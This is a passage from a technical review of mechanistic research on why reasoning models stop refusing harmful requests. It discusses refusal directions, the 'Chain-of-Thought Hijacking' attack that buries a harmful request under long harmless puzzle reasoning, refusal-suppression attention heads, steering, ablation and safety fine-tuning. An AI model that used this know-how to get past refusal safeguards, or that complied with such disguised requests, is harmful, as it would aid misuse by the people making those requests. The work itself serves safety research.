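Steering early in the trace has an advantage even if the first token doesn't encode a decision, because it can change every sentence that follows. The experiment therefore needs a condition that keeps the original trace fixed after steering, as in Yang and colleagues' fixed-trace runs. In that condition, three accounts of the first token predict different results.

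| Edit | The first token stores the verdict | The first token only influences the wording | The trace works out the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the first token, original trace kept | Changes outcomes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Push at the first token, new trace written | Changes outcomes | Changes outcomes | Effect fades |
| Same push late in the original trace | Little effect | Little effect | Changes outcomes |

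Strong enough steering just before the answer could force a refusal under any of these accounts, so the steering strength $\lambda$ should be small enough to change only some outcomes. The test is also worth repeating with a direction extracted at each position.

No published experiment on refusal appears to have made this comparison. Yang and colleagues steered at every token position, and Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ablated at every position. Esakkiraja and colleagues extracted their direction just before the trace but applied it throughout the prompt and the generated text. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of tool-call decisions when the models could think, whereas a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. This is good evidence that the direction affects the decision, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs before the trace.

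On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards calling a tool reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking and 29% without. If the decision were final before the trace, thinking should make no difference, so the gap suggests that it isn't final. But the steering also acted on many more tokens in the longer output, which could explain the gap.

The closest test comes from Zur and colleagues, who studied four reasoning problems unrelated to safety. From each token of a response by Llama-3.2-3B, they generated ten continuations while steering the model towards an alternative answer. In the example they describe in detail, steering worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote the word "loss" in a problem about profit and loss. After that, steering hardly worked. The unsteered model's uncertainty about the answer also dropped sharply at that token.

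The researchers added the vector at every token from the starting point onward, so an earlier start meant more steering in total. That could explain a gradual decline in steering's effect as the start moved later, but not a sudden collapse, because starting one token later removes only one addition of the vector. In this example, the model could still be steered well into its reasoning and became resistant once it had written a particular word. It is not known whether refusals behave the same way. The prompts with decisive opening sentences would be a good place to test this, because the experimenter already knows where the outcome stops varying and could apply equal amounts of steering just before and just after that point.

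## A refusal signal that weakens over long harmless reasoning

If the outcome can still change during a trace, a gradual fall in the refusal signal might cause the change. The best evidence for such a fall comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* by Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal in chat models. The paper presents an attack that uses long stretches of harmless reasoning to weaken refusal, with compliance rates of 94% to 100% on four commercial models. It then looks for the cause inside open models, mainly Qwen3-14B.

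*Refusal dilution* is a proposed explanation for why the refusal signal weakens over long harmless reasoning. Attention heads build each new activation from a weighted mixture of earlier tokens, and tokens from a harmful request push that mixture towards refusal. As harmless reasoning tokens without this effect accumulate, the request makes up less of the mixture, until the refusal signal is too weak to stop the model from answering.

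A simplified attention head shows when this would happen. Suppose that the request has $m$ tokens, that there are $n$ other tokens, and that each request token gets $a$ times the weight of any other token. The request's share of the head's attention is then

$$\frac{ma}{ma + n}.$$

With $m = 30$ and $a = 100$, the share falls from 75% when $n$ is 1,000 to 6% when $n$ is 47,000. With $a = 1{,}000$, it falls only from 97% to 39%. So whether and how much a long trace drowns out a request depends on how strongly the heads favour that request.

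### A direction that controls refusal

Zhao, Fu and colleagues first computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-14B as a difference of means and checked that it affects behaviour. Ablating the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

They had chosen this direction from many combinations of layer and token position because ablating it reduced refusal the most, so the 91% may slightly overstate the effect. They also don't report what ablation did to ordinary reasoning, which got worse when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed similar directions. Still, with effects this large both ways, the direction almost certainly matters for refusal.

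They then used the projection onto this direction as their measure of the refusal signal:

$$R = \hat r^\top h_{\text{last}},$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token of the text that the model has processed. The causal check shows that large artificial changes in $R$ alter refusal. Whether the smaller changes that occur naturally over a trace also alter it is a separate question.

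### Six lengths of harmless reasoning

In the length experiment, every prompt contained the same puzzle and one request, which was harmless, openly harmful, or harmful but disguised by a stock role-play. Zhao, Fu and colleagues took a trace with 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle and cut tokens from its middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. They ran the model over each version and recorded $R$ at the last token.

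Cutting the middle keeps the opening and the ending the same at every length, including the words just before the reading.

$R$ stayed near zero in the early layers at every trace length and became pronounced only after about layer 15 of 40. In the late layers, it fell as the trace grew for both kinds of harmful request but stayed fairly stable for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern more weakly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the longest trace length that fitted in memory.

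This is the pattern expected if the refusal signal decays. The traces for harmless requests had the same cuts, so they also rule out some simple alternatives, such as a drift in all activations at late positions or an effect of the cuts.

However, the stability of $R$ on harmless requests doesn't show that the effect is specific to safety. Suppose $R$ starts at 10 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one, and a long trace reduces both by 70%, to 3 and 0.3. On a graph, the line for the harmless request would look almost flat, even though both values had fallen by the same proportion.

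Long traces may therefore weaken everything the model represents about the request, including neutral properties such as its topic or language. Tracking a direction for one of these properties over the same traces would test this. If that direction fades as quickly as $R$, the problem is a general difficulty with long contexts, and better safety training alone might not fix it.

In the original run, the model finished the puzzle, reasoned about the request, and then answered. The experiment cuts the text off at the end of the puzzle and measures $R$ there, so a low $R$ might also mean only that the model is still thinking about the puzzle. The signal could return as soon as the trace mentions the request again. Measuring $R$ again after the model has discussed the request, just before it answers, would show whether the signal returns.

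The reading also relies on a single direction, which may capture harm as well as refusal and may fit poorly at the end of a long trace. The paper doesn't give the number of requests or puzzles averaged in the curves, so it is hard to judge how far the result would generalise.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues also compared $R$ between successful and failed attacks, measuring it at the last token of the finished response. By then the model had already written a refusal or a harmful answer, so a difference in $R$ could be a result of the outcome and can't show what caused it.

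### Longer reasoning and compliance

If a weakening refusal signal causes compliance, models should comply more often after longer reasoning. In a pilot study, Zhao, Fu and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the last condition changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning.

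Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result. When they forced a distilled Llama model to keep reasoning, its answers became safer. Their model had only the harmful request to think about, so the extra tokens were presumably about that request, whereas those in the dilution experiment were about a puzzle. The number of tokens may matter less than what they are about. The traces that probably reinforced refusal in Yang and colleagues' experiments also support this.

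A study of long prompts fits this reading. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on harmful aims they had to infer from material scattered through a long context. The models refused these less often than openly stated requests, particularly in longer contexts. Raising the reasoning effort improved refusal only to a limited extent, and the traces suggested that the models had become better at recognising the harmful intent.

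Zhao, Fu and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini while running their attack on 50 requests.

| Reasoning effort | Compliance rate | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 72% | 36 of 50 |
| Low | 76% | 38 of 50 |
| High | 68% | 34 of 50 |

Compliance rises and then falls as reasoning effort increases, but the largest gap between conditions is four requests, or 8 points. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so we can't tell from these results whether compliance really peaks at low effort or effort has no effect. The results also don't support the idea that more reasoning steadily increases compliance.

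The 72% success rate at minimal effort is more informative. That setting is meant to produce the least reasoning, so the prompt itself may account for much of the attack's success on GPT-5-mini. Zhao, Fu and colleagues point out that the effort setting is not the same as the observable length of a trace, and OpenAI doesn't specify how closely one controls the other. Outside researchers also can't read the model's activations to check whether its refusal signal falls.

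### Attention to the request

Refusal dilution is a claim about attention, so Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured how attention to the request changes with length. Let $\alpha_t$ be the attention weight that a head gives to prompt token $t$, let $H$ be the tokens of the harmful request, and let $P$ be the tokens of the puzzle in the prompt. The attention ratio of that head is

$$\text{AttnRatio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}.$$

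The request and the puzzle stay the same at every trace length, so a change in the ratio can't come from a change in the prompt. On average, the ratio fell about 17%, from 0.190 with a 1,000-token trace to 0.158 with a 4,000-token trace. The decline was clearest in the later layers.

A worked example shows what such a fall means. The rows give the shares of one head's attention.

| Situation | Request | Puzzle in the prompt | Trace and other text | Attention ratio |
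|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trace | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Long trace that draws equally on both | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Long trace that also favours the puzzle | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the long trace has halved the head's attention to the request, which is exactly what dilution means, yet the ratio hasn't moved. The reason lies in how a head computes its weights. It gives each token a score $s_t$ and divides by the total over all tokens, $\alpha_t = e^{s_t}/Z$. The trace enters the total $Z$, which is the same in the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels:

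$$\text{AttnRatio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t \in P} e^{s_t}}.$$

The measured fall therefore shows that the heads scored the puzzle as more relevant relative to the request after a longer trace, which is not dilution. This shift may well weaken refusal, and it fits a model that has become focused on one task. But the weakening would then come from the competing task, so the result is closer to override than the name "refusal dilution" suggests.

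Heat maps for ten successful attacks show little attention to the request and most of it on the harmless reasoning as the harmful answer begins, but they don't compare different lengths. The ratio was measured at the last token of the response, for traces of up to 4,000 tokens, while $R$ was measured at the end of the trace, for traces of up to 47,000 tokens. No experiment in the paper measures attention and the refusal signal at the same position over the full range of lengths.

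Direct evidence of dilution comes from guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026) measured the total share of attention that six of these models placed on an unsafe passage. As harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, that share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. If attention had been spread evenly, it would have fallen by a factor of about 128, so the attention heads evidently compensated for most of the added length.

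When the longer inputs repeated the unsafe passage, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone was not the cause. This result doesn't transfer directly to reasoning models, because guardrail models don't write a long trace before their verdict. But it suggests a simple test for reasoning models, which is to repeat the request near the end of a long harmless trace and see whether $R$ recovers.

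### Disabling attention heads

Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested whether the attention heads that attend less to the request as the trace grows matter for refusal. They ranked the heads in the middle and later layers by how closely their attention ratio tracked trace length, and kept the 60 whose ratio fell most consistently. Disabling six of these reduced the refusal component $R$ more than disabling six random heads did. Among the selected heads, those in earlier layers had the larger effect.

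The random heads show that the loss doesn't result from disabling just any six heads, but they are a weak comparison for the claim about length. A head's attention to the request can fall only if the head attended to the request to begin with, so the selection favours heads that do, and many random heads probably don't. Disabling heads that attend to the request would reduce $R$ even if length had no effect on them.

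A closer match would be heads that attend to the request just as strongly after a short trace but keep doing so after a long one. If disabling those heads reduces $R$ equally, the effect comes from disabling heads that attend to harmful requests, whether or not their attention declines with length. The ranking may also reflect noise. With four lengths, for instance, one head in 24 would show a ratio that falls at every step by chance.

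Separate evidence that particular attention heads support refusal comes from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025). It describes heads that attend strongly to the empty reasoning span when a model responds to a harmful request without thinking. Intervening on these heads weakened refusal, and the most influential ones were in the lower layers. Because they attend to the empty span instead of the request, reasoning probably affects refusal in other ways besides reducing attention to harmful words.

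The head experiment measured $R$, not compliance. It shows that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but not that their decline over a long trace causes the model to comply, because disabling a head removes all its contributions, whereas a longer trace reduces only some of them. Evidence for that causal claim would require restoring the contributions that a long trace reduces.

### The missing rescue experiment

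A rescue experiment would take a long harmless trace after which the model complies, restore the refusal signal to its value after a short trace, and check whether the model refuses again. Nobody appears to have published one, so the fall in $R$ could help cause compliance or only accompany it.

The dilution account also suggests a more specific rescue, which acts on attention and leaves the refusal direction alone. If a long trace has reduced the request's share of a head's attention from $p_0$ to $p$, the experimenter can multiply the unnormalised weights of the request tokens by

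$$\lambda = \frac{p_0\,(1 - p)}{p\,(1 - p_0)}.$$

In the earlier example, restoring the share from 0.04 to 0.08 takes a factor of about 2.1. If the account is right, this should raise $R$ and make the model refuse harmful requests again while still answering harmless ones. If $R$ recovers but the model still complies with harmful requests, something else must be outweighing the signal, or later layers must not be using it.

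An experiment that tries to restore refusal needs a control model with no safety training. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that an early edit to attention restored refusal in some models, but it also reduced harmful content in a model with no safety training, which had no refusal to restore. An edit can therefore appear to restore refusal when it has only disrupted the harmful answer.

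The closest published result comes from steering with text instead of activations. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that take both images and text. A separate safety model scored each reasoning step, and the system inserted a short reminder to think safely whenever a score was too low. On one benchmark, R1-Onevision's compliance with harmful requests fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Allowing reminders only in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

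In that study, sampling up to 20 alternative next steps without a reminder failed to produce a safe enough one, so the failures weren't just bad luck. Telling the models to think again also failed when the reminder didn't mention safety. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the models can still behave safely but that attacks make them unlikely to do so.

That conclusion is compatible with both hypotheses, because a reminder could strengthen a weakened signal or help an intact one outweigh its competitor. A reminder also adds a safety cue that the trace never contained, so it doesn't restore anything to an earlier value. Their test varied how many steps from the start could trigger a reminder, so it didn't cover reminders that come only late, the case that matters most for decay. Ri and colleagues inserted reminders later in the trace, but they didn't measure a refusal signal or use long harmless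 traces.

### How long steering lasts

A failed rescue would be hard to interpret if the edit's effect wore off before the model answered. Studies of other behaviours suggest that how long steering lasts depends on whether the experimenter keeps applying it.

Steering can keep working when it is repeated throughout an answer. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B away from self-doubt by adding a fixed vector at every paragraph break. From the 6th paragraph to the 50th, between 39% and 47% of the unsteered model's paragraphs opened with a marker of doubt such as "Wait". With steering, the figure never exceeded 0.5%, while a random vector of the same magnitude left it at 40–43%. The figures for later paragraphs come only from answers that reached that many paragraphs, and answers were limited to 6,144 tokens, far short of 47,000.

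Steering results over 20-turn conversations depend on the vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) filtered out variation that the target concept shares with other concepts in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their vector held a joint score for concept and fluency at 80%, while other steering methods drifted. A joint score can fall because the concept fades or because the text deteriorates, and only a fading concept would mean that steering had worn off.

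Brief steering can also have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, in four models that included Qwen3-14B. This often had much of the same effect as steering every token, including on refusal. On mathematics problems, the steering still influenced the format of the final answer after the model had finished reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave longer generations to future work.

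A short intervention may need to be stronger to compensate. For a single attention head, Zhu and Zhu derived the strength $\beta$ at one position $j$ that best matches a push of strength $\lambda$ at every position in a set $S$:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight of position $i$ before normalisation. If 128 positions have equal weight, one push has to be 128 times as strong as each of the pushes it replaces. A comparison between an early push and a sustained one can therefore mislead if both use the same strength.

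Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect of a brief push persists through the edited activations or through the words the model writes. Vitenko tested the role of the activations by running 789 steered answers through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, keeping the words the same. The edits had almost no effect beyond the next token. Immediately after an edited position, the probability of the next token changed by a median factor of 793. Elsewhere the median factor was 1.00, and it was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of tokens.

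These edits changed only about 1% of tokens, so the result may not hold for experiments that edit every token of a trace, such as the trace-only ablations by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Steering within a single token also seems to depend on the added vector staying in place. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), subtracting the vector at a later layer cancelled its effect on simple word tasks in all fourteen cases tested, unless the subtraction came late in the network.

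In a rescue experiment, the edit therefore has to include the tokens from which the model starts its answer. If a researcher restores the refusal signal only at a few tokens in the middle of a 47,000-token trace, keeps the rest of the text fixed and sees no refusal, that result doesn't count against decay, because the edit would probably have faded before the answer began.

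## A refusal signal that drops at the end of thinking

An October 2025 study of ten open reasoning models reported that, in the models that performed poorly on safety benchmarks, a probe's refusal score rose early, stayed high during reasoning, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. If harmless reasoning were diluting the refusal signal, the signal should instead weaken slowly, over thousands of tokens. The researchers called the sharp drop the *refusal cliff* and traced it to a small set of attention heads. When they switched those heads off, the models complied with fewer harmful requests.

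On this account, the models recognise a harmful request and keep a signal for refusing it until they start the answer, which sounds like override. The final drop is well supported, but it is much less certain that the refusal signal stayed intact until then, as override requires.

### How the probe scores a trace

Five of the ten models, including Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The other five belong to the distilled R1 family, and two of those had extra safety training.

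The probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activation $h_j$ at token $j$ and returns a probability of refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^\top h_j + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

To train the probe, the researchers gave a model a prompt, the complete trace and the end-of-thinking tokens, and recorded the last-layer activation at the final token. The refusal examples came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. A reply counted as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. The compliance examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. With only 256 examples, the probe exceeded 95% accuracy on held-out data, which suggests that refusal and compliance are easy to tell apart.

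The researchers then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. They rescaled positions to run from 0 to 100 so that traces of different lengths lined up.

In the poorly aligned models, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family until the end-of-thinking tokens, where it fell. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

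### Which readings to trust

The probe was trained on a single token position, the last one before the answer, so its readings are most trustworthy there, where the score is low. The high scores earlier in the trace, which the researchers call the plateau, come from positions not used in training.

The low final score is also close to inevitable. The probe is meant to predict whether the model will refuse, so if it works, it must give a low score just before a harmful answer and a high one just before a refusal. The difference between the two groups of models at the final token therefore mostly reflects whether they refuse, which their answers already show.

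Whether a model counts as "well aligned" also depends on the prompts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Qwen3-8B complied with most of the harmful prompts and Phi-4-Reasoning with nearly half. If the refusal signal generally drops before a model complies, the drop should appear in these models on the prompts they answer.

So the new information is in the plateau, which has two possible meanings. The probe's training classes differed in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so the direction it learned may partly track harm. A high score halfway through a trace about a dangerous request might mean that the model is inclined to refuse, or only that it still represents the subject as dangerous. The researchers use both descriptions, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that chat models encode harm and refusal separately, so a model that represents harm but isn't inclined to refuse could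 produce the same plateau.

Using the last layer adds to the problem, because activations there mainly serve to choose the next token. Just before the answer, that token is often the first word of a refusal or a compliant reply, while in the middle of a trace it is the next word of the reasoning.

*First Token Matters* (2026) shows that deep-layer readings can mislead at another position, the start of reasoning. It uses the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into next-token predictions. In the deep layers, openings such as "Okay" rose towards the top of the predictions and displaced refusal words such as "Sorry", whether the model went on to refuse or to give a harmful answer. A low refusal reading at that point therefore reflects how traces usually open and doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse.

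The score must reflect something about the content and not only token position, which would be the simplest artefact. If position alone produced the plateau and the drop, both should also appear on harmless prompts, but the researchers report the drop only on harmful ones.

Comparing refused and answered requests within one model would help to identify what that is. The distilled Llama model refuses about two-thirds of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Researchers could train a probe at the plateau positions, using only harmful requests. If refused and answered requests had equally high plateaus under this probe, something late in the process would have to separate them. If the answered requests already scored lower in the middle of the trace, the drop at the end would be only the last stage of an earlier difference.

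The way the score is plotted can also hide a gradual decline. The function $\sigma$ flattens out near 0 and 1:

| Raw score $W^\top h + b$ | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0.018 |

If the plateau lies near 1, the raw score could halve from 8 to 4 without any visible change, and a further fall to −4 would then look like a sudden collapse. Plotting raw scores would show whether the drop is really sudden. Rescaling the positions also hides whether the plateau is lower in traces of 10,000 tokens than in traces of 500, as dilution predicts.

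Even so, dilution can't explain a sharp drop at the end-of-thinking tokens. In the earlier example of a simplified attention head, the request had 75% of the attention after 1,000 other tokens, and five more tokens would reduce this only to 74.9%. Something specific to the end of the trace must cause the drop.

### Shorter traces, smaller drops

The researchers also cut traces short at various points, inserted the end-of-thinking tokens and made the model answer. When less of the trace remained, the refusal signal dropped less and the model refused more often.

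Some of the change in the drop may be mechanical. If the cut comes before the refusal score has finished rising, the score falls from a lower peak and so drops less. But a smaller drop of this kind wouldn't make the model refuse more often.

This experiment is better evidence about timing than the plateau is, because every shortened trace ends with the same tokens the probe was trained on. With the position held constant, refusal becomes less likely as the trace gets longer, so the change can't all happen in the last few tokens. Something builds up or weakens during the trace, and its effect on the answer becomes visible only when the trace closes.

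The refusal signal could drop at the end of thinking because a competing signal grows with each step of planning, or because the safety signal itself fades as the trace gets longer. Shortening the trace, or clipping, doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a shorter trace has both fewer tokens and less text about carrying out the request.

Yang and colleagues found that the trace seemed to reinforce refusal in the distilled Llama model, one of the ten models here. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused after reasoning, whereas the refusal signal drops at the end of thinking when models reason their way to a harmful answer.

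### Tracing the drop to attention heads

The end-of-thinking tokens are nearly identical in every trace, but the score drops only on harmful requests, so the researchers suspected that some attention heads were bringing in information from earlier text.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe's raw score is one too. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$W^\top h + b = b + W^\top h_0 + \sum_{i,k} W^\top \Delta h_{i,k} + \sum_i W^\top m_i,$$

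where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $\Delta h_{i,k}$ is what head $k$ in layer $i$ writes to the stream, and $m_i$ is what the MLP in that layer writes. For each head, the researchers took its output at the position of the drop, set the outputs of the other heads in that layer to zero, and gave the result to the probe:

$$s_{i,k} = W^\top \Delta h_{i,k} + b.$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A small fraction of heads had strongly negative scores, meaning that they reduce the refusal signal. The researchers call them *refusal suppression heads*.

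This score measures only what a head writes directly along the probe's direction. A head in an early layer can also change what later layers compute, but the formula counts that effect toward the later layers. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which heads to test, but it is not yet evidence that those heads cause compliance.

### Switching the heads off

For the causal test, the researchers multiplied the output $o$ of each selected head by a factor $\gamma$:

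$$o' = \gamma\, o.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the head's contribution, and values between 0 and 1 weaken it. The experiments used 0 and renormalised the output to keep its size stable, because generation can otherwise break down.

Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token on JailbreakBench. The tests on generated replies used only 1% or 3%, because switching off more could make the text collapse. With 3% off, compliance fell below 10% on both JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak.

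The "3% of these heads" ablated in the abstract is 3% of all heads, though the phrase sounds like 3% of the suppression heads. According to the method, the percentages are the thresholds that define which heads count as suppression heads. The distilled Llama model has 1,024 heads, so 3% is about 31.

The size of the improvement depends on where each model started. The distilled Llama model originally complied with 32.0% of JailbreakBench requests and 19.0% of WildJailbreak requests, while the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 31.2% and 38.0%. On WildJailbreak, a fall to just under 10% would be a drop of about 28 points for Qwen but only about 9 for Llama. Jiang and colleagues had measured 51.2% compliance for the same Llama model on WildJailbreak requests, so the starting rate depends heavily on which requests are selected and on the judge.

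General damage to a model can also lower compliance, because a harmful answer has to be coherent and useful. Llama Guard, the judge here too, is unlikely to mark a garbled reply as harmful. *When Thinking Backfires* reports the opposite experiment, in which removing heads that support refusal lowered the refusal rate more than removing random heads did. The cliff study describes no random-head comparison and doesn't report how often the ablated models refused harmless requests.

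The paper also doesn't report how ablation affected reasoning ability, since its reasoning benchmarks cover only models that the researchers later fine-tuned. The researchers warn that ablation may harm performance on other tasks, because one activation can carry information for several kinds of task.

They also mention *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model compensate when an earlier part is missing. If a head lowers the raw refusal score by 3, removing it should raise the score by 3. But if later layers react by pushing the score 1 point back towards compliance, it rises by only 2. Self-repair can therefore make a suppression head look less important than it is, so a head may still have a role even if removing it doesn't raise refusal. When removing a head does raise refusal, self-repair can't easily explain the increase.

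### Suppression or lost support

The ablation result favours suppression over decay because the researchers added no refusal vector. They took components away, and refusal returned. Whatever produces refusal must still have been available, which a large push towards refusal could never have shown. (Renormalising the output can strengthen or weaken the remaining heads, so the edit is not purely a removal, but that is a minor qualification.)

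But a cliff can arise in two ways, and this ablation would work in both. Suppose that before the end-of-thinking tokens, some components add 6 to the raw refusal score and others subtract 2.

| At the end of the trace | For refusal | Against refusal | Raw score | Raw score with the opposing heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition grows | 6 | −8 | −2 | 6 |
| Support disappears | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

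Only the first row shows suppression in the usual sense. In the second row, the opposing heads do exactly what they did earlier, but the support for refusal is gone. Switching off the opposing heads still makes the score positive in that case. Tracing the heads at the position of the drop can't distinguish the two cases, because it identifies the heads that oppose refusal there but doesn't show which heads changed.

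An experimenter can fix this by measuring each head's contribution both on the plateau and at the end, then resetting the suppression heads to their plateau values instead of switching them off. This would return the score to 4 in the first row and leave it at −1 in the second.

The researchers identified the heads at the end-of-thinking tokens, but their scaling formula applies the ablation at every token position. If the heads were also off while the model wrote its trace, it could have written a more cautious trace, and that text could have produced the refusal. This is a serious possibility because Yang and colleagues found that a trace rewritten under steering kept about half of the effect after they switched the steering off. Keeping the original trace and switching the heads off only at the end-of-thinking tokens would test the cliff separately from changes in the trace.

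The name "suppression heads" may be misleading. The answer has to draw on the trace somehow, and attention heads at the end-of-thinking tokens are a natural route. When the trace for a harmful request ends with a plan to help, the heads that carry this plan into the answer will count as suppressing refusal, though they may carry the trace's plan into the answer on every request. Switching them off would partly disconnect the answer from the trace, so the model would behave more as it does with an empty trace. An empty trace made the distilled R1 models much safer in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

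This explanation is speculative, but it can be tested on harmless problems. If it is right, a model that works out a sum correctly in its trace should give a different result in its answer more often when the same heads are turned off. If the heads act only against refusal, the answer should match the trace as often as before. The explanation would also account for the clipping result, because a shorter trace leaves less of a plan to carry forward.

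Either way, what competes with refusal remains unidentified. The experiments show that certain heads weaken the refusal signal at the end of the trace, but don't link those heads to a drive to complete the task.

### Training on the largest drops

If poorly aligned models already contain what they need to refuse, a little training might be enough to repair them. The researchers tested this with a method that they call Cliff-as-a-Judge, which selects training examples by the size of the drop. For each example they computed

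$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I',$$

where $I$ is the highest refusal score during the trace and $I'$ is the score at the end. A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.1 gets 0.8, while one that scores 0.9 throughout gets 0. They ranked about 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set in this way and fine-tuned the two distilled models on the 700 with the largest drops.

They compared this with training on all the examples, on those that keyword matching marked as unsafe, and on those that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. The table gives compliance on the two safety benchmarks and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

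| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama / Qwen | WildJailbreak, Llama / Qwen | MMLU-Pro, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All examples | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Keyword matching | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
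| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

The abstract gives the share of data used as 1.7%, but the introduction gives 1.3%. The abstract's figure is correct apart from rounding, since 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75%. The introduction's figure would mean about 520 examples, which matches none of the training runs.

Compliance fell from between 19% and 38% to between 3% and 6%, which is impressive for so little data. The researchers call this comparable to training on the full set, which is a little generous, because the full set did better in all four comparisons. On WildJailbreak, the Qwen model's compliance was 6.0% with the smaller set and 1.0% with the full set. The smaller set reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 0.7 to 1.0 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 for the full set. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the smaller set changed scores by less than a point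 in either direction.

The smaller downside may come from less training. Training made one pass through the data in batches of four, so 700 examples meant 175 updates, while the full set meant about 10,000. The published comparison doesn't include a control trained on 700 randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing examples with large drops and how much comes from a few hundred safety examples already having a large effect.

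The selection rule may also work for a reason unrelated to suppression. A large drop requires a high score during the trace and a low one at the end. If the plateau partly measures harm, the rule selects plainly harmful requests that the model was about to answer anyway. Those would make good training examples whether the model complied because of decay, override or something else.

As with the ablation, the paper doesn't report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. Safety fine-tuning can make these refusals much more common, as Ri and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B.

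## Compliance that grows after training on harmless reasoning

Switching off the refusal suppression heads made models comply less, but it didn't show what purpose those heads served. A common suggestion is that they serve a drive to complete the task, by which researchers usually mean that a model continues with a plan despite signs that it should stop. But to explain compliance, this drive has to be measurable in the activations.

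### What would count as a drive

A direction that carried such a drive would have to pass three tests:

1. It is separable from refusal, so that it measures more than the absence of a refusal signal.
2. The signal along it rises during traces that end in a harmful answer.
3. Returning that signal to its earlier value restores refusal of harmful requests, while the model still answers harmless ones.

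The first test is the hardest because the obvious way to find a compliance direction, subtracting the average activation for refusals from the average for compliant answers, gives the refusal direction with its sign reversed. In the simplified model where refusal depends on the margin $s - c$, activation along this direction would rise whether the safety signal $s$ fell or the competing signal $c$ grew.

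An experimenter can deal with this by removing whatever a candidate vector $v$ shares with the refusal direction,

$$v_\perp = v - (\hat r^\top v)\,\hat r,$$

and steering with the remainder. This guards against the kind of overlap that eroded safety in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering chat models towards compliance loosened their safeguards too, so such an effect isn't specific to reasoning traces. A cleaner approach would be to find the direction using harmless tasks only, by comparing traces that press on with traces that stop to question the task.

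Two other explanations could produce the same behaviour.

| Explanation | What changes in the activations | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task-completion drive | A signal separate from refusal rises | During the trace |
| Lowered judgement of harm | The harm signal falls | During the trace |
| Weaker safety training | Refusal is already weaker for the same prompt | Before the trace |

### Harmless training, harmful answers

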